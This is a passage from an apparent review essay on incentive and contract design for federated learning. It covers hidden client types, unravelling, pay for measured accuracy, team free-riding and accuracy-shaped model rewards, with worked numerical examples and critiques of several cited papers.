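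Suppose the server knows how many clients of each type there are, but not which is which. Ding and colleagues prove that it still does as well as if it knew each client's type. The server sets the deadline at 1.5 and pays 17.6 per unit. Type C can meet the deadline but would lose money at that price, while type B would make money but is too slow. In general, any type with a lower cost than the best one must also be slower, or it would have ranked higher. Only type A accepts, and it earns no rent. The server paid a rent in the two-type example because it wanted work from both types.

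The server needs to know the number of type A clients, because it divides the total amount of data it wants among them. If it knows only that each client has a 20% chance of being type A, there may be none, and the server would then get no data. With three clients, the probability of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. The server therefore has to accept more types. Ding and colleagues study a simple contract that offers one task and one reward to a chosen group of types and nothing to the rest. The reward has to cover the highest cost in the group, and the deadline has to give its slowest member enough time.

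This is why the server does not always hire the clients that rank highest. With three clients, its best group is A, B, D and E, even though C ranks above both D and E. The group's longest communication time plus its largest cube root is 8.5 + 5.6 = 14.1, lower than the 7.5 + 7.1 = 14.6 for A, B, C and D. Type C is fast, but a group that includes D has to wait for D anyway, and C's high cost would raise everyone's pay. Even without C, clients earn large rents. A type B client receives 175.6 per unit for data that cost it 9.3.

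Uncertainty about how many clients there are of each type matters less as the federation grows, because the actual share of each type approaches its probability. Ding and colleagues prove that with unlimited clients the server again hires only the best type and loses nothing. The uncertainty is therefore a minor concern for a keyboard app with millions of users, but it would matter to a consortium of five hospitals.

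In the simulation, the contracts cut the server's cost by up to 73.72% when there were many clients. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the saving was up to 45.69%. Both savings are relative to a single contract that waits for the slowest type of client and pays everyone at the highest cost, which is about the most expensive way to hire them all.

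Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning*, add a third trait, the client's loss if its private data leak. Clients add random noise to their updates to protect their data. A client's computation, communication and privacy costs combine into one marginal cost per record, which the server uses to rank clients. This single ranking is enough because each contract specifies only a number of records. If contracts also let clients choose how much noise to add, two clients with the same total cost could prefer different contracts.

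Wu and colleagues compared four schemes with eight types of client. The server earned most when it could see all costs, and the clients then earned nothing. A menu of contracts earned the server almost as much and left the clients some profit. The clients did best, and the server worst, when the clients split a fixed reward in proportion to their data. A menu designed to maximise total welfare achieved as much of it as full information did, so in this model hidden costs need not reduce the total, although they change who gets the gains.

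Kang and colleagues found that the server's profit rises with the number of types, while Wu and colleagues found that it falls. I suspect both results depend on what else changes with the number of types. Offering more contracts to the same clients cannot reduce the server's profit, because the server could always repeat the old ones. In the two-type example, the best single contract earns 50 and the best pair earns 66.7. But a more varied set of clients can reduce profit, because they have more to hide. Both simulations add contracts and make the clients more varied at the same time, so profit could rise or fall.

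### When clients with good data leave

A menu of contracts can separate clients only if the hidden trait affects which contract they prefer. Training on 100 scans costs a hospital the same whether its labels are accurate or wrong, so both kinds of hospital will choose the same contract.

*Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly hidden information can damage collaboration when no money changes hands. It starts from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and the price, so more owners withdraw. Economists call this process unravelling.

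In their model, every client wants accurate predictions for the same target population, and a record costs them all the same to collect. Client j's data differ from the target by θⱼ. This is the largest gap that any candidate model could show between its error on the client's data and its error on the target, so here a higher θ means worse data. A client can train alone or join a coalition that pools records. The coalition's model has an excess error of at most

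2[α(1 + N)^(−γ) + β + ϑ]

where N is the total number of records, ϑ is the members' average θ weighted by their records, and α, β and γ are constants of the learning problem. More members bring more data, but a member with bad data raises ϑ for everyone.

If quality were visible, the best plan would admit everyone but collect records only from the members with the best data. In the version Capitaine and colleagues analyse, the server asks each contributor for as much data as it would give without leaving. A contributor with very good data would do well alone, so the server has to ask it for less.

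Every contributor therefore has a reason to exaggerate the quality of its data. If the server believes them, they all claim the highest possible quality and are all asked for the same amount. A contributor then gains from membership only if its data are worse than the coalition's average. Suppose three hospitals have θ values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.07. The average is 0.05, so the first hospital leaves. The average of the other two is 0.065, so the second leaves as well. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium in which no client randomises, the coalition is either empty or consists only of the client with the worst data.

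The result depends on how much data the server requires. The rule requires so much that each contributor is barely better off staying than leaving, so any overstatement by its partners drives it out. If the server required each hospital to contribute only as many records as it would collect alone, a hospital with good data would stay as long as the benefit of more records outweighed the lower average quality. Unravelling is most likely where quality varies widely and each client already has plenty of data.

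The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism could solve the problem with payments. Each member pays or receives an amount that reflects its effect on everyone else, so it does best by reporting honestly. But Capitaine and colleagues show that at least one member would have to receive money, and they assume that the coalition has no money to pay out.

Their alternative is to test the data. Each joining client sends the server a small random sample, which the server compares with a few reference records from the target population. For a two-label task, the server flips the labels in the client's sample, mixes it with the reference records and looks for a model that fits the mixture. If the client's data resemble the reference data, the flipped labels contradict the reference labels and no model fits well, so a good fit means that the data differ. The server then uses its estimate to set each client's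 contribution, slightly favouring the client so that a measurement error does not drive it away.

With high probability, every client joining is then an equilibrium, although the theorem does not rule out other equilibria. Clients no longer gain by exaggerating their data quality, because the server does not ask them about it. However, they have to give the server some raw records, which federated learning was meant to avoid. The proof also assumes that these records are a random sample, but a hospital could send its cleanest scans.

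### Changing the contract during training

After clients sign a contract, phones can lose their connection, hospitals can reassign their computers, and the server may turn out to have misjudged its clients from the start. Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, criticise earlier contract menus for fixing the terms until training ends.

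In one scheme, the server starts with an estimated probability for each client type and offers a menu of contracts based on those estimates. During training, it monitors how clients behave and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose low-cost clients finish 90% of rounds on time and high-cost clients finish 60%. If the server initially assigns each type a probability of 50%, one late finish lowers the probability that the client is low-cost to 20%. The server later proposes a revised contract if enough of the budget remains and the model is still improving. If the client refuses, the old contract stays in force.

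Tan and colleagues tested this with 45 clients and ten client types, revising the contracts after 25 of 50 rounds. They measured the server's utility, which combines the model's value and the speed of training, minus payments to clients.

| Dataset | Clients with similar data: fixed menu → revised menu | Clients with different data: fixed menu → revised menu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 76.76 → 77.20 (+0.6%) | 70.20 → 73.37 (+4.5%) |
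| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 77.16 → 79.20 (+2.6%) | 58.66 → 59.29 (+1.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 34.67 → 44.48 (+28.3%) | 38.70 → 43.18 (+11.6%) |

The gain is small in four of the six cases. The 28.3% gain may be partly due to chance, because the fixed menu did worse on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data than when their data differed, while on the other two datasets it did better with similar data. Tan and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. Their headline gain of 45.76% is an average over four rival methods on CIFAR-10 with differing data. In that setting, the gain over a fixed menu was 11.6%.

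Renegotiation can also reduce the server's profit, an effect their model omits. In the two-type example, a client that picks the small contract reveals that its cost is high. The server would then like to raise its task from 11.1 units to 25, because the extra data are worth 33.3 and cost only 27.8 to produce. But a low-cost client that expects this will also pick the small contract, wait for the revision and earn 25. To prevent that, the server has to pay 125 for the large contract from the start, and its profit drops from 66.7 to 62.5. Tan and colleagues' incentive constraints compare contracts within one menu, so they do not account for this waiting. Revising contracts helps when circumstances change or the first guess was poor, but when types are fixed and the server already knows how common each is, it does better by committing to the original terms.

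### What the server must know and observe

Tan and colleagues' more basic objection is that the server may not know the distribution of types when it writes the first menu. Kang and colleagues assume the server has learned this from earlier observations, and Ding and colleagues suggest market research.

In the two-type example, the server loses little profit if its estimate of the share of low-cost clients is moderately wrong. If it assumes that half the clients have low costs when the true share is 10% or 90%, its profit is about 7% below what the best menu would earn. But if it assumes a share of 90% when the true share is 10%, it asks high-cost clients for just 0.8 units each and earns 24.8 instead of 52.6.

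Errors about the costs themselves are more dangerous. The best menu leaves low-cost clients indifferent between the two contracts. If their cost is 1.01 instead of 1, they earn 10.1 on the large contract and 11.0 on the small one, so they switch, and the server's profit falls from 66.7 to 44.4. A high-cost client whose cost is 2.01 refuses to join. The server can protect itself by paying a little more than the theory requires. Adding 4.5 to the large payment keeps low-cost clients on that contract up to a cost of 1.05 and reduces expected profit by only 2.25.

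The more serious assumption is that the server can see whether a client has delivered what it promised. Ding and colleagues say the server knows how much data each client trains on because it uses those amounts to weight the average, but the clients report the amounts themselves. Zeng and colleagues call data size the simplest measure of contribution and warn that many low-quality records may not help the model at all. Kang and colleagues have the server blacklist clients that misbehave and withhold their pay, which works only if the server can detect the misbehavior. A server can measure how long an update takes, but the time alone doesn't distinguish a fast phone from one that skipped half its training passes.

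If a client can claim 100 units while training on 10, the menu no longer separates low-cost clients from high-cost ones. A low-cost client that takes the large contract then earns 101.1 instead of 11.1, and a high-cost client earns 91.1 instead of nothing. Both therefore choose it, and the server pays each 111.1 for data worth 63.2.

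## Paying for results when effort is hidden

A client can agree to a task and then do less work than it promised, so the server has to base payment on something it can measure, usually the accuracy of the client's model. The server tests the model on labelled records that it keeps private and pays more when the model gets more of them right.

A model's accuracy depends on luck as well as effort. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a buyer who receives a model with 74% accuracy. The buyer cannot tell whether the provider collected plenty of data but had bad luck with the sample, or collected very little.

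### Risk and incentives

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied how to pay an agent who dislikes risk when the principal can see only the result of the work. Tying pay to the result gives the agent a reason to work, which a fixed wage does not, but it also exposes the agent to bad luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. The best contract therefore leaves the agent with some risk to encourage some effort.

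In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run on average. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would require one unit of it and pay a flat 0.25. When the owner sees only the running time x, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)², so the repairman gets 0.06 if the machine breaks down at once and 1.56 if it lasts for two units of time. His effort falls to half a unit, and a weighted sum of the two parties' gains falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

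Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple formula for pay that consists of a fixed amount plus a share α of measured output:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement, and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. If the noise comes from the test set, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of test records. If the best share is 0.5 with 100 test records, it is 0.8 with 400 and 0.2 with 25. A server with little test data should tie less of a cautious client's pay to the result.

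Holmström proved in 1979 that an extra signal, even a noisy one, improves the contract if it carries any information about effort that the result does not. Other clients' scores can provide such information. If every hospital's accuracy drops in the same round, the task has probably become harder, and the server should not cut anyone's pay for it. The lecture warns, however, that comparing agents who work together can damage their cooperation or lead them to collude.

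Carroll's solution for clients that do not mind risk is to sell them the whole output, but this fails if they cannot pay for it. Contract theorists call this constraint limited liability, meaning that the server can pay the client but never charge it.

### Pay in proportion to accuracy

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, found a contract for this case that needs almost no test data. A server hires one risk-neutral client to collect data and train a model. With n records the model's expected accuracy is

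a(n) = A − d/nᵖ

where A is the best achievable accuracy, d reflects the complexity of the task and p is the speed at which errors shrink. The client chooses n, and the server sees only a noisy estimate of accuracy. It pays a fixed share s of the value of that measured accuracy.

A single test record is enough to run this contract. The server pays s if the model classifies the record correctly and nothing otherwise. A client whose model has an accuracy of 0.8 then earns 0.8s on average, the same as it would with a million test records. A risk-neutral client cares only about the average, so it collects the same amount of data either way.

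Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, when data are cheap enough, a share of 1/(p+1)^((p+1)/p) secures the server at least this fraction of its first-best profit:

1 − 1/(p+1)^((p+1)/p)

The fraction is 75% when p = 1 and about 70% when p = ½. It falls towards its lower bound of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as p approaches zero. When data cost more, the server has to raise the share to persuade the client to join, but the lower bound still holds.

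The proof relies on the accuracy under the proportional contract being equal to the first-best profit. Let A be the best achievable accuracy, and let g be the gap between A and the first-best model's accuracy. The data for the first-best model cost p × g, so the server's first-best profit is A − (1+p)g. Under the proportional contract the client collects less data, and the gap grows to exactly (1+p)g. The model's accuracy is then also A − (1+p)g, so the server's profit falls short of the first-best profit only by the share it pays out.

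In the earlier example, A = 0.95, p = ½ and each record costs 0.00001. In the first-best outcome, the client collects 4,642 records and the server earns 0.811. Under the contract, the server pays the client 29.6% of the value of accuracy, and the client collects 2,063 records. The model's accuracy is then 0.811, so the server pays 0.240 and keeps 0.571.

The client's work costs only 0.021, so it makes a profit of 0.219. Most of the payment is for accuracy the client could have reached with very few records. A server that knew the cost of data could offer a share of 8.6% instead. It would get a worse model, trained on about 907 records, but keep 0.676. The higher payment lets the server write a contract without knowing the client's exact cost or how hard the task is. In this example, the guarantee holds as long as the best achievable accuracy is above about 21%.

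Repeated dealings are less favourable to the server. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also study a client that does not know which kind of data the server needs and must learn this from the server's payments. They measure how far the server's total payoff over T rounds falls short of what it would get by using the best available model every round for free. With proportional contracts, this shortfall grows as T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) if the server does the learning itself. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about twice as large with proportional contracts. Under the contract they construct, the server would pay for the first 1,000 of those rounds, then reuse models from that period without paying.

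All these results assume that the accuracy formula is exact and that both sides know its shape. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas are usually only upper bounds on error, and that a client may discover the true curve as it trains.

### Pay for passing a test

Saig and colleagues reach a different answer for a buyer who has a fixed budget, wants the most accurate model it can get, and places no value on leftover money. Under reasonable conditions, the best contract pays the whole budget if the model's test accuracy reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise.

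Suppose a client already has a small dataset that can train a model to an accuracy of 0.8. For another €1,000, it could collect a large dataset and reach 0.9. The server's operator wants to set the smallest bonus that makes collecting the large dataset worthwhile for the client.

| Test records | Correct answers needed for the bonus | Smallest bonus that works | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
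| 1 | 1 | €10,000 | €9,000 |
| 10 | 9 | €2,776 | €2,043 |
| 100 | 86 | €1,181 | €1,095 |

With one test record, the extra data raise the chance of a bonus by only ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be ten times the cost of the data. With 100 records, the extra data raise that chance from 8% to 93%, so a much smaller bonus is enough. A proportional contract would have to pay €10,000 times the measured accuracy, or €9,000 on average, however many test records the server had. The main difference between the two designs is that a larger test set reduces the required payment only under a threshold contract.

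For two levels of effort, Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest possible budget is

B = (c₂ − c₁) / D

where c₂ − c₁ is the extra cost of the higher effort and D, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of test results are. D is 1 if the results never overlap and 0 if they are identical. The best contract pays for results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort. This is the same rule that statisticians use to decide between two hypotheses, known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With more than two levels of effort, a threshold is still best if higher accuracy is always stronger evidence of more data and if returns to effort diminish in a particular sense.

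In tests on a public database of learning curves, which record how accuracy improves with more data, the cheapest contract was a threshold contract in more than 85% of cases. Restricting the buyer to simple contracts generally raised the budget by less than 1%. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a neural network and a method based on decision trees both needed about 23,000 records to reach 94% accuracy. But the decision trees required a far larger budget, because their test results made it harder to tell one amount of data from another.

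A threshold is risky when the server misjudges the learning curve. If the large dataset in the example would actually give an accuracy of 0.85, it raises the chance of passing the 100-record test to only 46%. The expected gain is then €445, so the client does not spend the €1,000. In the experiments with estimated curves, underestimating the achievable accuracy reduced performance gradually, but even a small overestimate could lead the provider to use the smallest possible dataset.

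Proportional pay is harder to game than a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström's lecture describes a salesperson with a monthly sales target who pushes sales into the next month once the bonus is either assured or out of reach. A client that checks its own accuracy as it trains could time its effort in a similar way. Under proportional pay, each additional point of accuracy earns the same reward, so the client gains nothing from such timing.

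*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the best contract earns the principal 3.5 and the best proportional one earns 3. But it also shows that if the principal knows only the average result of each action, and not how results vary around it, a proportional contract gives the highest guaranteed profit. I would therefore use a threshold only where the server has a good test set and has seen similar clients train before.

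### When quality and effort are both hidden

Neither design lets clients choose between contracts according to the quality of their data. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) combine a menu of contracts with payment for results in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. Each contract has a fee f, which the client pays before training, and a reward R, which the client receives only if its own model passes the server's test. If the model fails, the client loses the fee.

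A client has data of quality θ, which measures how well its records cover the range of possible cases, and chooses an effort e. It passes the test with probability θe, and its effort costs ce²/2. Its expected payoff is

θeR − f − ce²/2

The client does best with an effort of

e = θR/c

that is, its quality times the reward, divided by the cost. A client with better data works harder for the same reward because its work is more likely to pay off. At this effort, its payoff is θ²R²/2c − f.

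Let G be the server's gain from a model that passes. If the server could see the client's quality, it would set the reward R equal to G, so the client would receive the full value of its effort. The server would then take the client's entire profit through the fee, achieving the first-best even though effort is hidden. When quality is also hidden, a high-quality client can take the contract meant for a low-quality one and pay the lower fee.

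Tian and colleagues nevertheless print R = G as the best reward for every type. This does not follow from their own constraints. The fee for the lower type must leave it willing to join, so

f_L = θ_L²R_L²/2c

A high-quality client that took this contract would make a profit of (θ_H² − θ_L²)R_L²/2c. The server has to leave that client the same profit, as an information rent, on the contract meant for it. A larger R_L therefore forces the server to lower the high-quality client's fee, an effect the printed rule omits.

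Let q be the share of high-quality clients. Raising R_L slightly increases the surplus from low-quality clients at the rate (1 − q)θ_L²(G − R_L)/c and increases the rent at the rate q(θ_H² − θ_L²)R_L/c. The server should stop where these are equal, which gives

R_L = G × (1 − q)θ_L² / [(1 − q)θ_L² + q(θ_H² − θ_L²)]

The reward for the higher type stays at G, because there is no better type to be tempted by it. Suppose the two qualities, 0.5 and 1, are equally likely, and G and c are both 1. The lower type's reward, R_L, is then 0.125/(0.125 + 0.375) = 0.25.

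| Contract | Low-quality client: reward, fee | High-quality client: reward, fee | Server's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-best, with quality visible | 1, 0.125 | 1, 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Corrected menu | 0.25, 0.008 | 1, 0.477 | 0.266 |
| High-quality clients only | None | 1, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One reward, no fee | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.156 |
| Printed rule | 1, 0.125 | 1, 0.125 | 0.125 |

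The printed rule gives both types the same contract, and the server earns only the fee that a low-quality client will pay. The server would earn more by turning low-quality clients away, or even by dropping the fee and halving the reward. The corrected menu keeps low-quality clients but gives them little reason to work, and their effort is 0.125, compared with 0.5 at first-best.

The error matters less in the setting that Tian and colleagues simulated, where the client types are too similar to earn much rent. The simulation used ten equally common types with qualities between 0.790 and 0.835. With more than two types, the same calculation compares each type with the next one up and counts all the clients above it. The lowest type's reward should then be about 10% below the server's gain, and the ninth type's about 1% below.

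The simulations used MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the MNIST task, each client held between 1,000 and 16,000 records. The clients' models were 93% accurate on local data but only 46% on the server's test, because each client's records covered only some of the cases. Tian and colleagues therefore set low pass marks, from 23% for the lowest type to 41% for the highest.

The paper compares three schemes on both datasets. The shared model was most accurate when the server paid clients through the menu and also gave better-paid clients more weight in the average. The paper ranks menu payments with equal weights second and equal payments with equal weights third. It plots these differences without stating their size.

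The comparison favours their method in two ways. Their baseline weights all clients equally, whereas standard federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more records. The better-paid clients had more records, so part of the improvement may come from weighting clients by their number of records. The simulated clients also exert the effort that the formula prescribes, as in Kang and colleagues' simulation.

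### Ten clients and one result

Tian and colleagues test each client's own model. If the server can measure only the shared model, paying for results again lets clients free-ride. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for workers whose joint output is visible but whose individual efforts are not.

Suppose ten clients produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs a client e²/2. The group gains most when each client supplies one unit of effort, the point at which the marginal cost of effort, e, equals the 1 that another unit adds to output. If the clients split the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what it adds, so it supplies a tenth of a unit. Total output falls from 10 to 1, and the group's gain after subtracting the cost of effort falls from 5 to 0.95.

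No other way of dividing the output fixes this for everyone, because each client would need to receive the full value of its own extra effort and the shares can add up to only one. Holmström proposes adding a principal who can pay out more or less than the team produces. In the example, the server could charge each client 9 in advance, then pay each one the entire output. Each client would then gain 1 from another unit of effort, so each would supply one unit. The server would collect 90 in fees and 10 in output, and pay out 100.

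Holmström concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output. By that reasoning, a phone company can use such a contract more easily than a consortium of hospitals that own the model jointly. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the contract does not generally produce the first-best outcome when members dislike risk. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output.

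Limited liability makes large teams expensive even for a server with money. Dütting and colleagues show that, if a project either succeeds or fails, each member's share of the reward must equal its cost of effort divided by the amount its effort adds to the chance of success. Suppose a shared model meets its target with probability 1 − ½ᵏ when k clients work, success is worth 1, and work costs each client 0.04. Four clients should work, since the fourth adds 0.0625, which is more than its cost. But each of the four would need 0.04/0.0625 = 64% of the reward, so their shares would add up to more than the whole. Three clients would need 32% each, leaving the server almost nothing, so it hires two at 16% each and earns 0.51 on average.

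*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* studies this problem outside machine learning, using payroll records from a copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams. It estimates that incentives and free-riding within teams caused two-thirds of the bonus system's inefficiency, and the form of the bonus caused the rest. A server that can reliably score individual updates can avoid the team problem.

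### Fees, test data and cheating by the server

A client that pays a fee in advance risks losing it. In the MNIST simulation, the lowest type's quality and effort imply that it passes the test only 22% of the time, so it would lose its fee in nearly four rounds out of five. The server could deduct the fee from past earnings, but new clients have none. Without fees, the server's best option in the two-type example is to offer everyone a reward of 0.5, which gives it a profit of 0.156, half the first-best. Fees are more realistic for companies, which can post a deposit and absorb some losses.

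Test data may also be scarce. Proportional pay requires only one test record, but the client's whole payment then depends on that record. This risk is tolerable for a client that receives many small payments but unattractive for one that trains once. The server cannot solve the problem by collecting a very large test set, because it could then train a good model itself. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a test set can be large enough to make hidden effort unimportant but still too small to train a good model. The number of records needed for the first purpose grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, while the number needed for training grows in proportion to it.

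Unrepresentative test data are a more serious problem, because adding more records of the same kind does not help. A hospital with many rare cases may fail a test made up of common ones, even though its records could be the most useful in the federation. Clients may also tailor their work to the test. Holmström models this in his lecture as a score that rises equally with useful effort and with manipulation. If each kind of effort costs e²/2, a payment of α per point produces α units of both. The total gain is α − α², which is highest at α = ½. The server should therefore offer only half the incentive it would offer with a perfect measure, and the gain is still 0.25 instead of 0.5.

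The lecture cites schools in Atlanta, where test scores affected rewards for teachers. Investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests. A client that obtained the server's test records could cheat much more easily, by training on them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the client cannot see the test data until it has finished its work.

The server may cheat too. Under a contract like Tian and colleagues', it gains by marking a good model as failed, keeping the fee and using the update anyway. Tian and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy. The team contract also gives the server a reason to sabotage the training, because in the example with ten clients, the server makes a profit of 9 for every unit by which output falls short.

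Xu, Nanda and colleagues, in *The Force of Compensation, A Multi-stage Incentive Mechanism Model for Federated Learning*, study this two-sided moral hazard. Their example is a medical association that supplies its scans and pays a company to build a model from them. Neither can see how hard the other works, but both can check the result after each stage. A failed stage ends the project, so a reward for a late stage also encourages effort in all the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the association should pay nothing at first, then pay the company the entire value created in the later stages.

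In an example with three stages, success is worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A stage succeeds with probability 0.6 times the parties' combined effort, and each party's payoff falls by the square of its own effort. The company's rewards for the three stages are 0, 0.41 and 3, which give the association an expected payoff of 0.361. Paying the company 0.5 in the first stage instead of nothing lowers that payoff to 0.295, which supports the case for delaying payment.

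But the last reward is too high. Both parties' efforts matter, so both need a stake in the result, and once the association has promised away the full value of the third stage, it has no reason to work in that stage. If it cuts the third reward from 3 to 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, both parties work in the last stage and the association's payoff rises to 0.468. Xu and colleagues varied the first two rewards in their comparison but not the third. Their model has only one data owner, so it leaves out free-riding among clients.

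### Contracts from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work still treats hidden types and hidden effort separately. *Carpe Diem* (2025) offers clients a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of effort, a time to join training and a reward. Higher types work more, join earlier and earn more. Because each contract specifies effort, the server must be able to check that the client supplied it.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026), which names federated learning as one application, assumes the server can see who participates but not what participation costs them. Each participant receives a share of the budget equal to the share of total value that would be lost if it left. When each client's cost is small compared with the budget, every equilibrium in which clients don't randomise secures nearly half the value of the best group the server could afford. The server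 needs no menu and no information about costs. But the rule pays clients for joining, and the model doesn't cover clients that join and then skimp on effort.

*Blockchain-based Secure and Truthful Entity Participation Scheme in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a menu that sets a minimum effective contribution and a payment for each type, subject to an overall budget. If the budget limit would put the contracts in the wrong order, the server gives neighbouring types the same contract. In the paper's simulations, clients do best by choosing the contract meant for their type and exerting effort. A committee selected by reputation audits the contributions and settles payments on a blockchain, which reduces the need to trust the server. The committee still has to find out how much work each client did before the blockchain can record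 its verdict.

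## Paying clients with the model itself

A consortium of hospitals may have no money to pay its members, but it has a model that they all want and that it can copy for free. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues that the model is often the better payment. A hospital cares mainly about making better predictions. A government sponsor may not be able to pay firms out of taxes. If the members had to pay one another, they would have to agree on the amounts, and some with valuable data could not afford to pay.

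A model works as payment only if the server can withhold it. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* assumes that clients that stay out get nothing, but a client could join with a single record and get the whole model. A server that can make weaker copies can also give some clients a less accurate model. Karimireddy and colleagues use this in a method they call accuracy shaping, where the accuracy of each client's model depends on how much data the client contributed.

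### A schedule that rises just faster than cost

Before anyone collects data, the server announces how accurate a model each client will receive for m records. As before, m* is the amount a client would collect alone, c its cost per record and M the total from all clients. The client receives:

| Client's contribution m | Accuracy of the model it receives |
| --- | --- |
| Up to m* | a(m), the same as if it had trained alone |
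| Between m* and m^max | a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*) |
| m^max or more | a(M), the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data |

Up to m*, the server adds nothing. The client would collect these records anyway, and free data would only lead it to collect fewer.

Once a client has m* records, collecting another would improve its own model by less than the record costs. The server makes up the difference with other clients' data, so that each extra record raises the model's accuracy by the record's cost, c, plus a small premium, ε, which makes it just worth collecting.

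The server cannot keep rewarding larger contributions with better models indefinitely, because its best model is the one trained on all the data. The rising line reaches that limit at the contribution m^max. A client that contributes more still gets the full model, but the accuracy each further record adds is worth less than the record costs, so the client stops at m^max.

Suppose each of the ten clients from the earlier example faces this schedule, and nine of them contribute 12,107 records. The tenth has these options if the premium is negligible:

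| Records from the tenth client | Accuracy it receives | Accuracy of the full model | Its utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.931 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.809 | 0.931 | 0.789 |
| 4,642 | 0.857 | 0.931 | 0.811 |
| 8,000 | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.811 |
| 12,107 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.811 |
| 16,000 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.772 |

The premium leads the client to collect 12,107 records. All ten clients make the same choice, so together they collect about 121,000, 26 times as many as under plain sharing.

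Every client receives the full model in this equilibrium, so the server never carries out its threat to hand out weaker ones. The threat still deters clients from cutting back. A client that dropped from 12,107 records to 8,000 would receive a weaker model, saving 0.041 in costs but losing slightly more than that in accuracy.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule collects more data if clients are free to leave and train alone. A client that leaves gets a utility of u(m*), so the server has to leave it at least that much:

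a(M) − cm ≥ u(m*)

As the premium shrinks to zero, accuracy shaping brings every client to this limit. Each of the ten clients then has a utility of 0.811, the same as when it worked alone, and the whole benefit of collaboration goes into collecting more data. Karimireddy and colleagues say that this benefits the model's eventual users, such as passengers in driverless cars. The clients themselves would be better off with far less data, since 21,544 records would maximise their total utility.

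A larger federation can get more data from each client because it offers a better model. Two such clients would each collect 9,283 records, exactly twice what each would collect alone. No client will collect more than 13,925, however many join, because accuracy cannot rise above 0.95.

The premium protects against the server underestimating a client's cost. If a client's true cost is 1% above the server's estimate and the premium is negligible, the reward for each record beyond m* is slightly less than the cost of collecting it. The client then goes back to collecting about 4,600 records and gets nothing from the others. A 10% premium protects against underestimates of nearly 10%. Each client then collects 11,376 records, only 6% fewer, and gains 0.007 from taking part.

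Clients with low costs have to collect more before the server adds anything, and they then receive less accuracy for each extra record, but they still end up with higher utility than clients with high costs. Suppose two hospitals have costs of 0.00001 and 0.00002 per record. They collect 8,749 and 6,184 records and share a model with an accuracy of 0.898. Their utilities are 0.811 and 0.775, the same as if each had trained alone, so a hospital that finds a cheaper way to collect data keeps the gain. Karimireddy and colleagues call this incentive compatibility, but it is not the incentive constraint of contract theory, because it assumes that clients cannot lie about their costs.

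### Tasks that no client would attempt alone

If each record costs 0.01, as in the earlier example, m* is zero. The schedule then starts at zero, and the accuracy of a client's model rises by just over 0.01 with each record the client contributes. Ten clients contribute about 71 records each and get a model with an accuracy of 0.713, whereas under plain sharing they would collect no records.

Four clients are enough to make the task feasible at this cost. With ten clients, accuracy shaping works up to a cost of 0.032 per record, above which the task is no longer worthwhile for the group. In simulations with up to thousands of clients, none of which would have started alone, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the total rose in proportion to the number of clients and fell in proportion to the cost per record. The difficulty of the task hardly affected it.

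There is also an equilibrium in which no client contributes. If the other nine clients collect nothing, the server has no extra data to offer the tenth, so the tenth collects nothing either. The theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium, so it cannot apply to tasks like this one.

Karimireddy and colleagues think clients are unlikely to end up in the zero equilibrium because it gives them lower utility, but the difference is only the premium. In the good equilibrium, each client spends 0.713 on records to get a model worth 0.713, so it has almost nothing to lose if the project collapses. Their other suggestion, that the server itself take part and commit to contributing some data, is more convincing. In this example, 45 records would be enough, the smallest dataset that gives the model any accuracy.

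### When the server cannot see costs

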